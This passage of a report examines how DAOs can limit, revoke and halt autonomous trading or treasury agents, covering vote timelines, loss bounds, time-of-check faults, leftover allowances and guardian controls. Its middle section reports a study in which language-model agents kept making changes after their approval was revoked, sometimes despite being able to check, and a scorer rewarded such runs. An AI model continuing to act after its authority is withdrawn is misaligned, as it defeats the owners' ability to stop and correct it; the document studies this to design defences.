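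Members would be able to inspect much more than they could under Chaos Labs. They would still need somebody to review the code, because a version number doesn't show that a program is correct. LlamaRisk planned for the security firm Certora to audit it. The proposal also let LlamaRisk adjust the numbers in the registry, which gave it more influence than its description of a risk manager who "only proposes" suggests. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) for August reported that none of the firm's ordinary accounts held a role in the deployed system.

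At the end of August the new system was on Ethereum but still needed a vote to activate it, and it is unclear whether members had activated it by December. Meanwhile people were making changes manually, with LlamaRisk publishing 15 sets in June and 13 in August. In June it also proposed cutting the wait between changes to six settings from 72 hours to 36 so that it could respond faster. If a steward may double a deposit cap in one change, a 36-hour wait would let it quadruple the cap within 72 hours. The DAO would be accepting a looser limit in return for speed, now with people making the decisions.

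### Language-model agents

Language-model agents under similar control appear to be much less documented. Chainlink describes a hackathon prototype that puts an AI trading agent behind a smart account. When the agent attempts a trade, the account pauses the trade while two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, examine the contract involved. If they rate the contract too risky, the account rejects the trade. The owner can read the logs and revoke the agent's session keys.

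That owner is one person, but a DAO could take the owner's place by owning the smart account, as at ENS. The prototype is evidence only that the parts fit together. Aave's agents are better evidence of what happens when such permissions are in use.

Aave's experience may not fully apply to agents that use language models. The March error was repeatable, so one simulation could have caught it, but a language model's outputs vary between runs. A DAO using such an agent would have even more reason to have the contract check the result of each action.

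## How long does a vote take to reach a running agent, and what can be lost meanwhile?

At five large DAOs, the required steps of a vote take between 5 and 35 days once a proposal is on-chain. An agent on Ethereum can complete a harmful transaction in about 12 seconds. The exposure window is the time from the agent's first harmful act until its permission stops working. If only a vote can revoke that permission, the amount the agent can move during the window depends on limits that members set beforehand.

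### The parts of the delay

If a treasury agent starts paying a fraudulent supplier and members want to revoke its role, up to eight delays add to the exposure window.

1. Noticing the fault. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, describe a theft of $625 million from the Ronin Bridge in 2022 that nobody detected for six days.
2. Drafting and review. Somebody has to write the payload, and others have to check it. Aave allows four days for comments and four more for an off-chain vote, and a security firm examines the payload before it goes on-chain.
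3. Wait before voting. Members read the proposal and can move or delegate their tokens before the governor takes its snapshot.
4. Voting. This takes three days at Aave and at least 14 at Arbitrum, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum.
5. Timelock. At the lending service Compound, the two-day wait starts only when somebody calls `queue`.
6. Execution. Aave has an automated service that triggers this step. If nobody triggers it within a seven-day grace period, the payload expires and members have to repeat the on-chain vote.
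7. Finality. The revocation works from the block that includes it, but for a while the network could in principle replace that block. Edgington, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, puts finality about 13 minutes away. A newer method can confirm a block in about 13 seconds, with weaker guarantees.
8. Message to another chain. If the vote and the agent are on different blockchains, the result has to travel between them.

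Fixed voting schedules can add to the delay. Under *The ArbitrumDAO's Procedures*, members submit on-chain proposals on Mondays so that voting starts on Thursdays. A member who finished a proposal on a Tuesday would wait six days to submit it. Lido, which stakes ether for its users, opens off-chain votes only once a month.

### Current timings at five DAOs

The table gives the shortest times each DAO's rules allow. Its sources are the pages from Aave and Compound, Uniswap's *Governance Process*, Arbitrum Foundation's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, Lido's description of its voting rules and Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*.

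| DAO and type of change | Before the on-chain proposal | Wait before voting | Vote | Waits after the vote | On-chain total | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave, routine | 8 days | 1 day | 3 days | 1 day | 5 days | November 2026 |
| Aave, voting rules | 8 days | 1 day | 10 days | 7 days | 18 days | November 2026 |
| Compound | No fixed time | 44 hours | 66 hours | 2 days | 6.6 days | August 2026 |
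| Uniswap | 12 days | 2 days | 7 days | 2 days | 11 days | April 2026 |
| Arbitrum, treasury spending | 14 days (recommended) | 3 days | 14–16 days | 3 days | 20 days | November 2026 |
| Arbitrum, software and chain settings | 14 days (recommended) | 3 days | 14–16 days | 18 days | 35 days | November 2026 |
| Lido | 7-day vote, once a month | None listed | 5 days | 3 days | 8 days | Vote length since March 2025 |

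According to Compound's documentation, any change takes at least a week. The actual minimum is slightly shorter because the contract counts blocks instead of hours. In 2021, members voted for a wait of 13,140 blocks and a voting period of 19,710 blocks, which they took to be two and three days, or about 13 seconds per block (Tally, 2021). Blocks now come every 12 seconds, so the same counts last 43.8 and 65.7 hours. Voting on *Update Comet version on Linea and Scroll* (Tally, 2026) accordingly began about 44 hours after publication and was due to end about 66 hours later.

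A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would shorten the interval between blocks to ten seconds. Compound sets both its wait before voting and its voting period in blocks. If those block counts stayed the same, the wait would fall to 36.5 hours and the voting period to just under 55 hours, without any vote at Compound.

How long a vote takes to stop an agent depends on what the agent does. At Arbitrum, stopping an agent that spends treasury money would take at least 27 days from the start of the recommended off-chain poll. Stopping one that could change the chain's software or settings would take at least 42 days.

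Aave has a five-day route that skips the off-chain vote, but only the DAO's active service providers can use it, and only for listed changes. Revoking an agent's role isn't listed by name, though it might fall under technical maintenance. If it doesn't, the full 13 days would apply.

According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, people who hold Lido's staked-ether tokens can lock them up to delay the execution of a passed vote by 5 to 45 days, depending on how many they lock. The rule protects them from the holders of LDO, the voting token, but they could also use it to delay a vote that stops an agent.

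Real votes take longer than these minimums. hvax.eth, in *[COMPOUND] Adopt Optimistic Governance for Market Parameter Updates*, posted in December 2025, gives the length of a full Compound vote as about 20 days in one place and more than 30 in another. The contracts need less than seven, so at least 13 days go to other steps, presumably drafting, discussion and review. Cutting a day from the timelock would barely change the total. A DAO would save more time by writing and auditing a revocation payload in advance, when it grants an agent its role.

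In June, LlamaRisk proposed halving the wait between some manual risk changes at Aave, and Aave's governance page still listed the proposal as pending in November. The page may be out of date, or the change may be waiting for new code.

### Votes and agents on different chains

Arbitrum's members vote on the Arbitrum network, but a decision to change its software must reach Ethereum before it takes effect. Arbitrum posts its results to Ethereum, where others have a set period to challenge them, and contracts on Ethereum accept a message from Arbitrum only after that period ends. The Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* gives the wait as at least a week.

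There is another three-day wait on Ethereum, so people who started withdrawing their money after the vote can finish before the change takes effect. The DAO can then implement the change on Ethereum or send it to the chains it governs. Treasury payments don't go through any of these steps.

Messages from Ethereum to other chains are much quicker. *All You Need to Know About One-Round Finality* estimates that a bridge can safely act on a block after 16 minutes on average. Two rounds of 32 block slots take 12.8 minutes, and the average wait for the current round to end adds 3.2 minutes.

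Aave's members vote on cheaper networks such as Polygon and Avalanche, but their token balances stay on Ethereum. One message carries a snapshot of Ethereum to the voting network, and another brings the result back. Ethereum then sends the approval to each chain where the payload has to run, and the timelock on that chain starts when the approval arrives.

An agent that works on several chains therefore has a separate exposure window on each. Compound's August proposal contained one message to Linea and another to Scroll. If a DAO revoked an agent's role on both networks this way, and the message to Scroll took longer, the agent could keep using its role on Scroll after losing the one on Linea. The total possible loss is the sum of the possible losses on the two networks.

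### How quickly people have reacted to incidents

The best recent measurements come from Elem and Talmon, who collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that emergency measures could have applied to 601 of them. They verified the timing of 52 responses. The median time to contain an incident was about 30 minutes when a fixed group of keyholders could act. Committees with delegated powers took about 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks.

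These medians understate the exposure window because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert, which leaves out the time before anyone notices the problem. Among the same cases, the median was 90 minutes for narrow shutdowns and 114 minutes for broad ones. A DAO that relies on people to halt an agent should probably plan for two hours or more.

Three dated cases fall in this range:

- At the lending service Radiant in October 2024, the attack began at 15:46 UTC and a committee had contained it on every chain by 17:40.
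- At Cork in May 2025, the team paused its remaining markets within about an hour, but the attacker had already drained the first one.
- In November 2025, the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze suspected attackers' accounts within two hours. It lost 78.5% of the funds anyway, because the freeze didn't stop the attacker from approving transfers by signature.

None of these attacks involved an agent whose limits were set by a vote. The closest comparison is Aave's agent, which Chaos Labs paused 87 minutes after the agent made a harmful update.

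One of Elem and Talmon's comparisons is good evidence that votes can decide what happens to frozen money, but not that they can stop an agent that is still spending. Votes appear to do best in it, with 87.8% containment success against 38.0% for keyholders, but the figure for votes comes from five cases, and in at least two of them somebody had frozen the money before the vote. On the Sui blockchain, for example, validators first refused to process the thief's transactions, and a vote then authorised the recovery.

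### How much an agent can move before the vote takes effect

An agent on Ethereum can get a transaction into the next block, which usually arrives within 12 seconds. As of late November, the next upgrade still had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). Aave's five-day minimum contains 36,000 block slots at the current speed, and the agent could act in all of them.

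*Governing the Ungoverned*, a self-published book by Chigaros, describes a trading bot that decides every 200 to 500 milliseconds. Such a bot would make 1.7 to 4.3 million decisions during a ten-day vote. But a decision moves no money until a block includes the transaction, so the number of blocks, 72,000 in ten days, is a better guide.

Without a cap, one block is enough to empty the account. With a rate limit, the loss $L$ during an exposure window of $W$ days has an upper bound:

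$$L \leq \min(F,\ C,\ K + rW)$$

Here $F$ is the money the agent can reach, $C$ is what remains of its lifetime cap, $K$ is the capacity of the rate limit and $r$ is the refill per day. The term $K + rW$ is the most the rate limit allows during the window, a full allowance at the start plus every refill. The agent also can't pay out more than $F$ or $C$.

For the table, suppose the capacity is $50,000, the refill is $50,000 a day, the lifetime cap is $5 million and the treasury holds more than the cap. Suppose also that somebody notices the fault at once and has a proposal ready.

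| What ends the exposure window | Length | Most the agent can move |
|---|---|---|
| A halt in the next block | 12 seconds | $50,007 |
| A halt by people on call | 2 hours | $54,167 |
| Aave's on-chain steps alone | 5 days | $300,000 |
| A seven-day vote | 7 days | $400,000 |
| Aave's standard process | 13 days | $700,000 |
| An Arbitrum treasury vote | 27 days | $1,400,000 |
| An Arbitrum software vote | 42 days | $2,150,000 |

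Elem and Talmon model the loss as the rate of damage multiplied by the time to containment. In that model, replacing a seven-day vote with a two-hour halt would cut the loss 84-fold. Under the rate limit, the maximum loss falls only about sevenfold, because the agent can spend the first $50,000 immediately, before any halt takes effect. A smaller capacity would reduce that initial loss.

Members can also set an agent's spending limits from the largest loss they would accept, and those limits have to be lower if only a vote can stop the agent. If they would accept losing $100,000 and a vote takes 13 days, they might allow a capacity of $35,000 and a refill of $5,000 a day. If somebody can reliably halt the agent within two hours, the same maximum loss would permit a capacity of $90,000 and a refill of $120,000 a day.

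### What the bound leaves out

The window for losses starts with the first harmful payment, even if the first alert comes much later. If a compromised agent pays a false supplier $1,000 a day, members may not notice for months. In the example, an agent spending at its maximum rate would reach its $5 million lifetime cap after 99 days.

An expiry date is a better safeguard against a fault that nobody notices. If an agent's mandate expires after 30 days, the exposure window can't exceed 30 days, even if a vote to revoke the mandate fails for lack of a quorum. But members then have to vote regularly to keep the agent running. At Arbitrum, where a treasury vote takes at least 27 days, they would have to start renewing a 30-day mandate within three days of its start.

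The bound applies to one limit at a time. An agent with separate allowances for four tokens can use all four, and 40 agents with the example's limits could move $16 million during a seven-day vote. The dollar value of a limit set in tokens also changes with the token's price.

The bound doesn't cover losses outside the limit, such as losses to Aave's borrowers or payments made through old token approvals and other keys. Some transactions the agent signed before a revocation may also go through afterward.

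A revocation proposal is public, so an attacker who controls the agent can see when the permission is likely to end and has a strong incentive to keep withdrawing the full allowance until then. Members should therefore treat $400,000 as a realistic loss once a seven-day vote has begun.

### Why DAOs keep the delays

Compound once let voting begin one block after a proposal. In 2021, members proposed a longer wait to allow time to check new contracts for errors and to move or delegate tokens before voting started. After a proposal passes, the timelock gives users a chance to leave before the change takes effect, which Compound calls a "time-delayed, opt-out" design.

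Other DAOs have since lengthened the delay before a vote takes effect. Arbitrum, for example, extended the wait after a software vote from three days to eight. In the forum thread *Constitutional*, the governance team at L2BEAT, which assesses chains like Arbitrum, supported the change because it gave users more time to withdraw and Arbitrum's Security Council more time to stop a malicious proposal.

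In March 2025, Lido extended its on-chain vote from three days to five. Delegates (people who vote on behalf of other token holders) had asked for more time to review proposals, and token holders needed time to override a delegate's vote. Turnout was also falling, with active voting power down from 88 million LDO in late 2023 to 64 million a year later. Lido offers no evidence that longer votes bring voters back. One participant in *Optimizing Lido On-chain Voting Timelines for Inclusive Governance* suggested eight days.

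In the example above, each extra day of voting lets a faulty agent move another $50,000. Lido's extension would add $100,000 to the maximum loss, and Arbitrum's would add $250,000. But the same delays protect the treasury from a bad payload. If a DAO cut every vote to two hours, it could stop an agent sooner, but somebody could also pass a payload giving the agent the whole treasury while most members were asleep.

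Lido also bases the length of its emergency pause on its voting time. A committee can pause withdrawals, and the pause ends automatically unless members extend it. The pause lasts twice the voting time plus one day, so that members can vote again if the first vote misses its quorum. When Lido lengthened the vote to five days, the pause became 11 days.

A DAO can instead vary the delay with the risk. Aave's longest delays apply to changes to voting itself, while one of its stewards can freeze a market immediately, although only a vote can unfreeze it. The proposal hvax.eth posted would let three members of a five-member council start a change to Compound's markets. The change would take effect after four days unless holders of 400,000 COMP, Compound's voting token, objected. This process would be much faster than a full vote, but it could loosen limits as quickly as it tightened them. Objectors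 would need as many votes as an ordinary proposal needs to pass, and they would normally have only three days to gather them.

### What "real time" can mean for a vote

Members can't vote on an agent's transactions as they happen. Even at Aave, the shortest route from proposal to execution takes five days. Nothing in the DAOs' rules suggests that they want to shorten ordinary votes to hours.

A vote can take effect as soon as its payload executes. If the DAO lowers an agent's cap in one block, the account applies the new cap to a payment in the next. Members can also approve rules in advance, such as one that blocks a trade if the price is more than 1% worse than an oracle's. The contract would check every trade within the trade's own transaction, so nobody would need to notice a problem or call a vote.

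This matters most when the harm is over quickly, as in Aave's two minutes of liquidations (about ten blocks). Neither a vote nor a two-hour halt could have prevented those losses, but a pre-approved check on the resulting price could have.

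## Can a transaction still go through after its permission is revoked?

An agent may keep some power to move the DAO's money even after a revocation payload executes. A contract may have checked the agent's permission before the revocation and not check it again, or the agent may hold another permission that the payload left in place.

### The gap between check and use

Suppose a treasury agent finds a supplier on the DAO's approved list and prepares a payment. Before the agent sends it, a payload takes the supplier off the list. The payment fails if the account reads the list again when it pays, but goes through if the account only verifies the agent's signature. Security researchers call the second case a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

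Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, argue that agents make this old fault worse because a person who loses authority halfway through a task usually stops, while an agent carries on until a check stops it. They add that a request and its revocation can always race each other, however good the check is. On a blockchain, the order of transactions settles the race. A payment that comes before the revocation in the same block is valid and nobody can reverse it, but one that comes after fails if the account reads the current permission.

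### What agents did after losing approval

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested language-model agents for this fault in ordinary software services, such as a ticket system and a code repository, not on blockchains.

Santos-Grueiro first collected 17 security advisories (public notices of faults that the makers had fixed) for OpenClaw and two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it, or carry out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In the other 12, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command in a different directory.

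Rereading the permission wouldn't fix those 12 faults. The check also has to compare the approval with the exact action, as the Roles Modifier does when it tests the bytes the Safe is about to execute. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are evidence that the fault occurs in real products but not of how common it is.

The next test gave five models 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After an agent started work, the researcher's software withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and others had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make. Each figure is out of 36 runs unless marked.

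| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of the tasks as possible cybersecurity work.

A notice almost eliminated unauthorised changes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet. Qwen often sent the change together with the preparation for it, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. In 14 of the runs without a signal, the agent could have found the change by reading the records again. Sonnet still went ahead in nine of them.

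A notice also can't help if the model has no chance to act on it. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, the software carries out an approved action without going back to the model. When Santos-Grueiro changed the facts after the model had requested its action, all 28 resulting changes went through without authority, but none did with a check just before the action. A DAO could therefore warn its agent about a revocation, but shouldn't rely on the warning.

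Measures of task success can miss actions taken after permission is revoked. On three retail tasks from a public benchmark, four of the models made changes after losing their approval, but the official scorer still gave them full scores because it compares only the final database. A DAO that judged an agent by its completed payments could miss the same violations.

The coding test was closer to real work. Agents had to fix two past bugs in a software library, test the fix and publish it to a production repository. After the agent read its permission to publish, the researcher revoked it. One route checked that the code and its destination were unchanged, but not that the permission still existed. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts on this route, and all 12 went through. The protected route checked the permission in the same step as the publication. None of the 12 revoked attempts on that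 route succeeded, and all 12 permitted ones did.

After the refusals, the agents published to a separate staging area in 11 cases, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in one. None of the three models checked the status before first trying to publish, although the instructions included a command for doing so. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so we can learn little from their runs.

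The protected routes refuse revoked actions by design, so their perfect record confirms only that the software works. The more useful finding is that capable models on the other routes usually broke the rule, even though they knew it, when nobody told them that the facts had changed.

The whole process took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker added less than 1 millisecond on average. That increase was measured against a simpler check that also verified authority, so it isn't the full delay from adding a check where there was none. On a blockchain, the main cost would be extra gas.

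### Operations in the same bundle

If a contract checks the agent's permission and makes the payment in a single step, the permission can't be revoked in between. ERC-4337 can create a gap between the two, because the entry point validates every operation in a bundle before it executes any of them. For example, if a bundle contains a committee's order to freeze an agent, followed by a payment from that agent, the payment could pass validation before the freeze takes effect.

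1. The committee's account validates the freeze.
2. The agent's account validates the payment. The freeze hasn't happened yet, so the payment passes.
3. The entry point executes the freeze.
4. The entry point executes the payment. Unless the account reads the permission again, the money leaves after the freeze.

A reader raised this problem in the discussion of *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs*, and the survey's author confirmed it. A validation result can include a time limit, but not a condition that the agent stays unfrozen. The policy function in ERC-7780 has the same weakness because it runs during validation.

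This gap lasts for only one bundle. The entry point validates again in any later bundle, and an account that checks the agent's permission during validation will reject the operation. ERC-4337 also normally allows only one operation per account in each bundle, but that operation can contain several payments.

The remedy is to check the permission again during execution. Some accounts may need to be changed to do this, because the entry point normally passes them only the call, not the signature that authorised it. ERC-4337's optional `executeUserOp` function gives the account the whole operation, so the account can identify the signing key and look up its current permission.

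In the draft ERC-8226, by Rossi and colleagues, the executor checks the mandate before making the agent's call. The registry then repeats every check when it records the amounts that moved. If a check fails at either point, the whole call fails and nothing moves.

Rossi and colleagues make one exception to rereading everything on each transfer. The registry queries the compliance provider about the principal only when the principal grants or extends a mandate, because with a query on every transfer, a provider that went offline could halt every asset that relied on it. Between queries, the registry relies on a freeze. They recommend short mandates where the asset has no eligibility check of its own. A DAO faces the same choice if its rules depend on somebody else's contract, but it has less reason to avoid reading a registry that it controls.

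An authorisation can also expire so soon that there is almost nothing left to revoke. *ERC-8273*, a draft standard by Li, Zha and colleagues (2025), has the blockchain clear each authorisation at the end of the transaction that uses it. The agent therefore needs a new authorisation for each transaction, and it can't act if the service that issues them is unavailable.

### Leftover allowances, orders and delegations

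Rechecking the agent's role doesn't help when the agent can use a permission stored somewhere else. The most common example is a token approval, also called an allowance, which stays in force after the DAO removes the role used to create it.

The risk depends on who holds the allowance. If a well-tested lending pool holds it, the remaining danger is a fault in the pool, but if the holder is an address that the agent controls, the agent can still take the tokens. Rossi and colleagues therefore advise principals to fix the permitted spender in any mandate that allows approvals. The advice also covers any other function that gives someone a later right to the principal's assets.

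Revocation can widen an agent's powers if the registry deletes the agent's mandate record. A token may apply mandate checks only to addresses that have a mandate and treat all others as ordinary users. The agent could then spend any leftover allowance without its old limits. ERC-8226 therefore requires the registry to keep the record and mark it as revoked.

Signed orders raise a similar problem. On some exchanges, such as CoW Swap, a trader approves an order and somebody else carries it out later. If a DAO revokes the agent's role before then, the order can still go through until it expires or the DAO cancels it. The DAO can also stop it by setting the exchange's allowance for that token to zero, but that would block orders from its other agents and managers. Short expiry times leave members fewer old orders to look for.

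Delegations are harder to find because they can exist off-chain. According to MetaMask's *Delegation*, an account signs a delegation and sends it to the recipient, and an app can keep it in an ordinary database until the recipient uses it. An "open" delegation names no recipient, so anyone who obtains it can use it. Because members can't find these permissions by searching past blockchain transactions, a DAO needs to keep its own copy of every delegation it signs.

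The account can cancel a delegation by calling the Delegation Manager. MetaMask's *Disable a delegation* confirms that any later attempt to use it fails. Removing the agent from a Roles Modifier role doesn't cancel the delegation; that takes a separate call to the Delegation Manager. McPeck and colleagues designed ERC-7710 so that one signature can create an open-ended delegation, which saves users from repeated approvals. This makes an expiry date more important, because a delegation that members have forgotten would otherwise last indefinitely.

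An unused signed permission can also survive revocation. Under ERC-8226, a signed grant must include the principal's current nonce, and the registry advances the nonce when it accepts a signed operation. A direct call, the simplest way for a DAO's payload to revoke a mandate, doesn't advance it. Anyone holding an unused signed grant could therefore submit it after the revocation, before its deadline, and restore the agent's mandate. If the DAO revokes with a signed operation instead, the nonce advances and the old grant becomes invalid.

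### Old permissions on a second chain

An agent on another chain can pass a correct check against an out-of-date copy of its permissions until the message about the revocation arrives.

One remedy is to make the second chain's copy of the agent's permission expire after a short period unless the main chain sends a message renewing it. After a revocation, the main chain would stop renewing it, and the copy would expire even if the revocation message got lost. Members wouldn't have to vote on each renewal, because a program could send it for as long as the main chain listed the agent as active.

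Santos-Grueiro worked out the limit for a similar arrangement between two services, in which one issues a temporary pass and the other accepts it. If a pass lasts for a time $\tau$ and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the true time, nobody can use the pass more than

$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after its issue, whether or not someone has revoked the permission behind it. With a one-day permission and clocks accurate to a minute, the longest possible delay is 24 hours and 2 minutes. With the rate limit from the earlier example, an agent could move about \$100,000 in that time.

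Shorter periods reduce the loss but stop more legitimate work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, about 95% of permitted changes finished before a 100-millisecond pass expired, compared with at least 99.69% for a 300-millisecond pass. A delay in messages between chains would stop the agent. Contractors could usually wait a day for their money, but an agent that protects loans from liquidation might need a longer period.

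Signatures can also be valid on more chains than members intended. ERC-8226 and ERC-4337 prevent this by tying each signature to one chain and one contract. But in the discussion of *ERC-8370*, a draft standard for agents that create other agents, the operator of a service that issues signed verdicts on agents' actions admitted that its signatures didn't name a chain or a contract. The operator then added a field for them.

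### Agents that create other agents

An agent may start sub-agents to share its work. Bucci and colleagues warn that the person who authorised the first agent may not know about the sub-agents, since the logs show only permitted activity by the original. They still advise against banning delegation, because without it agents tend to share credentials, which gives each of them more power than it needs.

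Whether revoking an agent's mandate also stops its sub-agents depends on where they got their authority. Under ERC-8226, every new agent needs its own grant, so the DAO has to revoke each sub-agent's mandate separately. Freezing the original agent wouldn't stop its sub-agents either, but freezing the principal would stop every agent with a mandate from that DAO.

With MetaMask's delegation contracts, an agent can pass on part of the permissions it has received. Each new delegation keeps all the restrictions of the one before it and can add more. Redelegator Finance's *Revocable Kill-Switch*, the documentation of a small project that uses these contracts, describes how disabling the first delegation also disables every delegation that depends on it. This doesn't stop a sub-agent that has a separate delegation from the DAO.

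ERC-8370 would apply a similar rule to whole mandates. No sub-agent's limit could be looser than its parent's, and freezing an agent would also stop all its descendants. But if each limit applies only to one agent, ten sub-agents under a parent with a €100 cap could each stay within the cap and together spend more than €100.

The draft's designer tried to prevent this by deducting each sub-agent's cap from its parent's. That stopped siblings from multiplying the total, but every new agent could hand out its own cap again to the next generation. *ERC-8370* reports a test in which a cap of 100 became a total of 300 over three generations. The designer found the fault by giving four language models the contract's code and running the attacks they suggested, and concluded that the contract would have to deduct each amount from every ancestor.

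The same review found that the contract stored a rule requiring agents to renew their mandates but never checked it, so a member reading the settings would have seen a safeguard that had no effect. *ERC-8312*, another draft, tracks spending against a cap, but its sample registry doesn't block payments.

A DAO can avoid much of this by having every sub-agent spend through one account and one role. Their payments then draw on a single allowance, however many agents there are. kpk's Sub-roles Modifier passes calls through the manager's role, so removing that role would stop all the manager's agents at once. The DAO couldn't stop an agent from copying itself onto another chain, but the copy could spend only the money it could reach there.

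### A checklist for the revocation payload

Members can draft most of this payload when they grant the agent its role. They should add to it whenever the agent gains a new permission.

1. Remove the agent from its role in every permission contract on the account, including older contracts that are still active.
2. Remove its session keys and any other key or module that lets it use the account.
3. Revoke its mandate for each target contract. Also remove any operator who could grant it a new one.
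4. Cancel signed grants that nobody has used. Under ERC-8226, the DAO can do this by revoking with a signed operation.
5. Set to zero every token allowance that the agent could have created. Search the record of past approvals, because the role's current settings may not include everything it once allowed.
6. Cancel the agent's open orders on each exchange.
7. Disable every delegation to the agent, using the DAO's own copies to find them.
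8. Repeat these steps for any sub-agent that has a permission of its own.
9. Withdraw any money the DAO can recover from the agent's separate wallet.
10. Send the same cancellations to every other chain where the agent works, and confirm that each one has executed.

Before the vote, someone should run the payload on a copy of the network and then attempt each type of transaction the agent could previously make. Any attempt that succeeds points to a permission that the payload does not revoke.

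## Who can stop an agent before a vote is finished?

Members can vote in advance to let a person or program stop an agent without another vote. They can appoint a guardian, write a rule that halts the agent automatically, set an end date for its permission, or delay its actions so that somebody can veto them. These methods can work faster than a vote, but members have to trust the person or program instead of relying on a vote.

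### Stopping quickly and loosening slowly

Under these controls, an agent's permissions can usually be tightened or halted immediately, while loosening them needs a full vote and a timelock. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, proposes a similar default because stopping needs less evidence than restarting. Under its proposal, a restriction authorised in advance for a specified risk applies at once and is reviewed afterwards. Restoring the permission takes new evidence and independent approval.

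*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has the same split for organisations' software agents. Either of two officers can lower a limit alone, but both must sign before anyone raises one. In *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026), a robot can give up privileges without its human operator's signature. The protocol's main guarantee is that no series of such steps can leave the robot with more privileges than it started with. For a DAO's agent, if $A_0$ is the set of transactions that members voted to allow and each halt can only remove some, then

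$$A_n \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0$$

A thief with a guardian's key could therefore stop payments but couldn't make any that members hadn't approved. The principle also limits someone who wins a vote in order to take money from the other members. That person can't use a higher spending cap until the timelock ends, which gives the others time to cancel the payload or withdraw their money.

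The principle works less well when a tighter rule can hurt somebody. The AAM/5C model justifies instant restrictions on the grounds that "a default refusal creates no new security risk". That is reasonable for an agent that pays invoices, but not for one that adds collateral to a loan close to liquidation. At Aave in March, the harmful update lowered a price cap, which looks like tightening. A hostile voter or guardian could also do damage by cutting a limit to zero.

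If restoring an account's access is meant to be slower than suspending it, the code has to enforce the difference. At Relay, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, any one member of the Security Council can suspend an account that is approved to make withdrawals. Relay's document *Security Council* says that restoring the account takes a governance action, but that the contract doesn't enforce a stricter threshold for restoring it. If the owner's key is quick to use, restoring could be as fast as suspending.

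A hostile majority might also try to shorten the timelock first and then loosen the agent's limits. Morpho, a lending service whose managers run separate vaults, prevents this. According to Morpho's *Timelock*, a manager who wants to shorten a delay must first wait out the existing one. Managers could lengthen a delay immediately in the first version of the vaults, but in the second they normally have to wait for that too, presumably because an excessive delay can block a change that depositors need.

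Members also need to be careful when they undo a mistaken halt. In the AAM/5C model, administrators republish the earlier policy under a new version number. If they restored the old number, permissions they had since revoked would work again too.

### Guardians and security councils

A guardian can judge a situation that no rule anticipated, but members have to trust the guardian to be available, judge correctly and keep the key safe. Spark gives the power to stop an agent to a freezer, a role separate from both governance and the relayer that moves the money. Governance appoints the freezer and the relayer. The freezer can halt every action on the contracts the relayer uses. In October 2025, Spark's *SAEP-02* (2025) put to a vote a change in the freezer's signers and signing threshold, to improve its response to incidents.

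Requiring more signatures for a freeze protects against a stolen key but slows the response. Suppose a committee has seven members, each with a 60% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others. The committee has about a 90% chance of collecting three signatures within the hour, but only a 42% chance of collecting five. At the lending service Liqwid, the core team can halt the market with one signature within 5 to 15 minutes if an oracle fails, while a separate group of guardians needs four.

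Lido limits what its committees can do. According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, the older 11-day pause needed approval from three of six signers and could be used only once, before a fixed expiry date. Lido's *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* defended this power by arguing that a mistaken pause would delay only withdrawals, and only for a limited time.

The replacement is a single permanent contract. According to its documentation (Lido's *CircuitBreaker*), a committee can pause each contract assigned to it once, then loses its power over that contract until members vote to restore it. The committee can't choose the length of the pause, end it early or move money. It also loses its authority if it doesn't send a transaction called a heartbeat at least once a year. The on-chain vote assigns 11 contracts to two committees, according to *What the vote is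 about*.

The pause lasts 21 days. Lido allows ten days for two votes in case the first misses its quorum, four for the shortest timelock and seven for analysis and preparation. Lido calls this the worst case, but Dual Governance can delay a passed vote for up to 45 days, so a pause could end before the vote takes effect.

Lido's pause is a useful model of a limited power. But by the spring of 2026, nobody had triggered the old system in three years, so there is no evidence of how fast a committee would use the pause.

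### Automatic circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, so nobody has to be available to trigger it. Members have to trust the rule and the data it uses, and an attacker may be able to trigger it on purpose. Lido has a contract called a circuit breaker, but people trigger it.

When attackers struck Balancer in November 2025, controls run by the monitoring firm Hypernative triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, every pool of the newest affected type that could be paused was frozen a minute later. Elem and Talmon describe the pause both as automatic and as triggered by the team, so people may have been involved.

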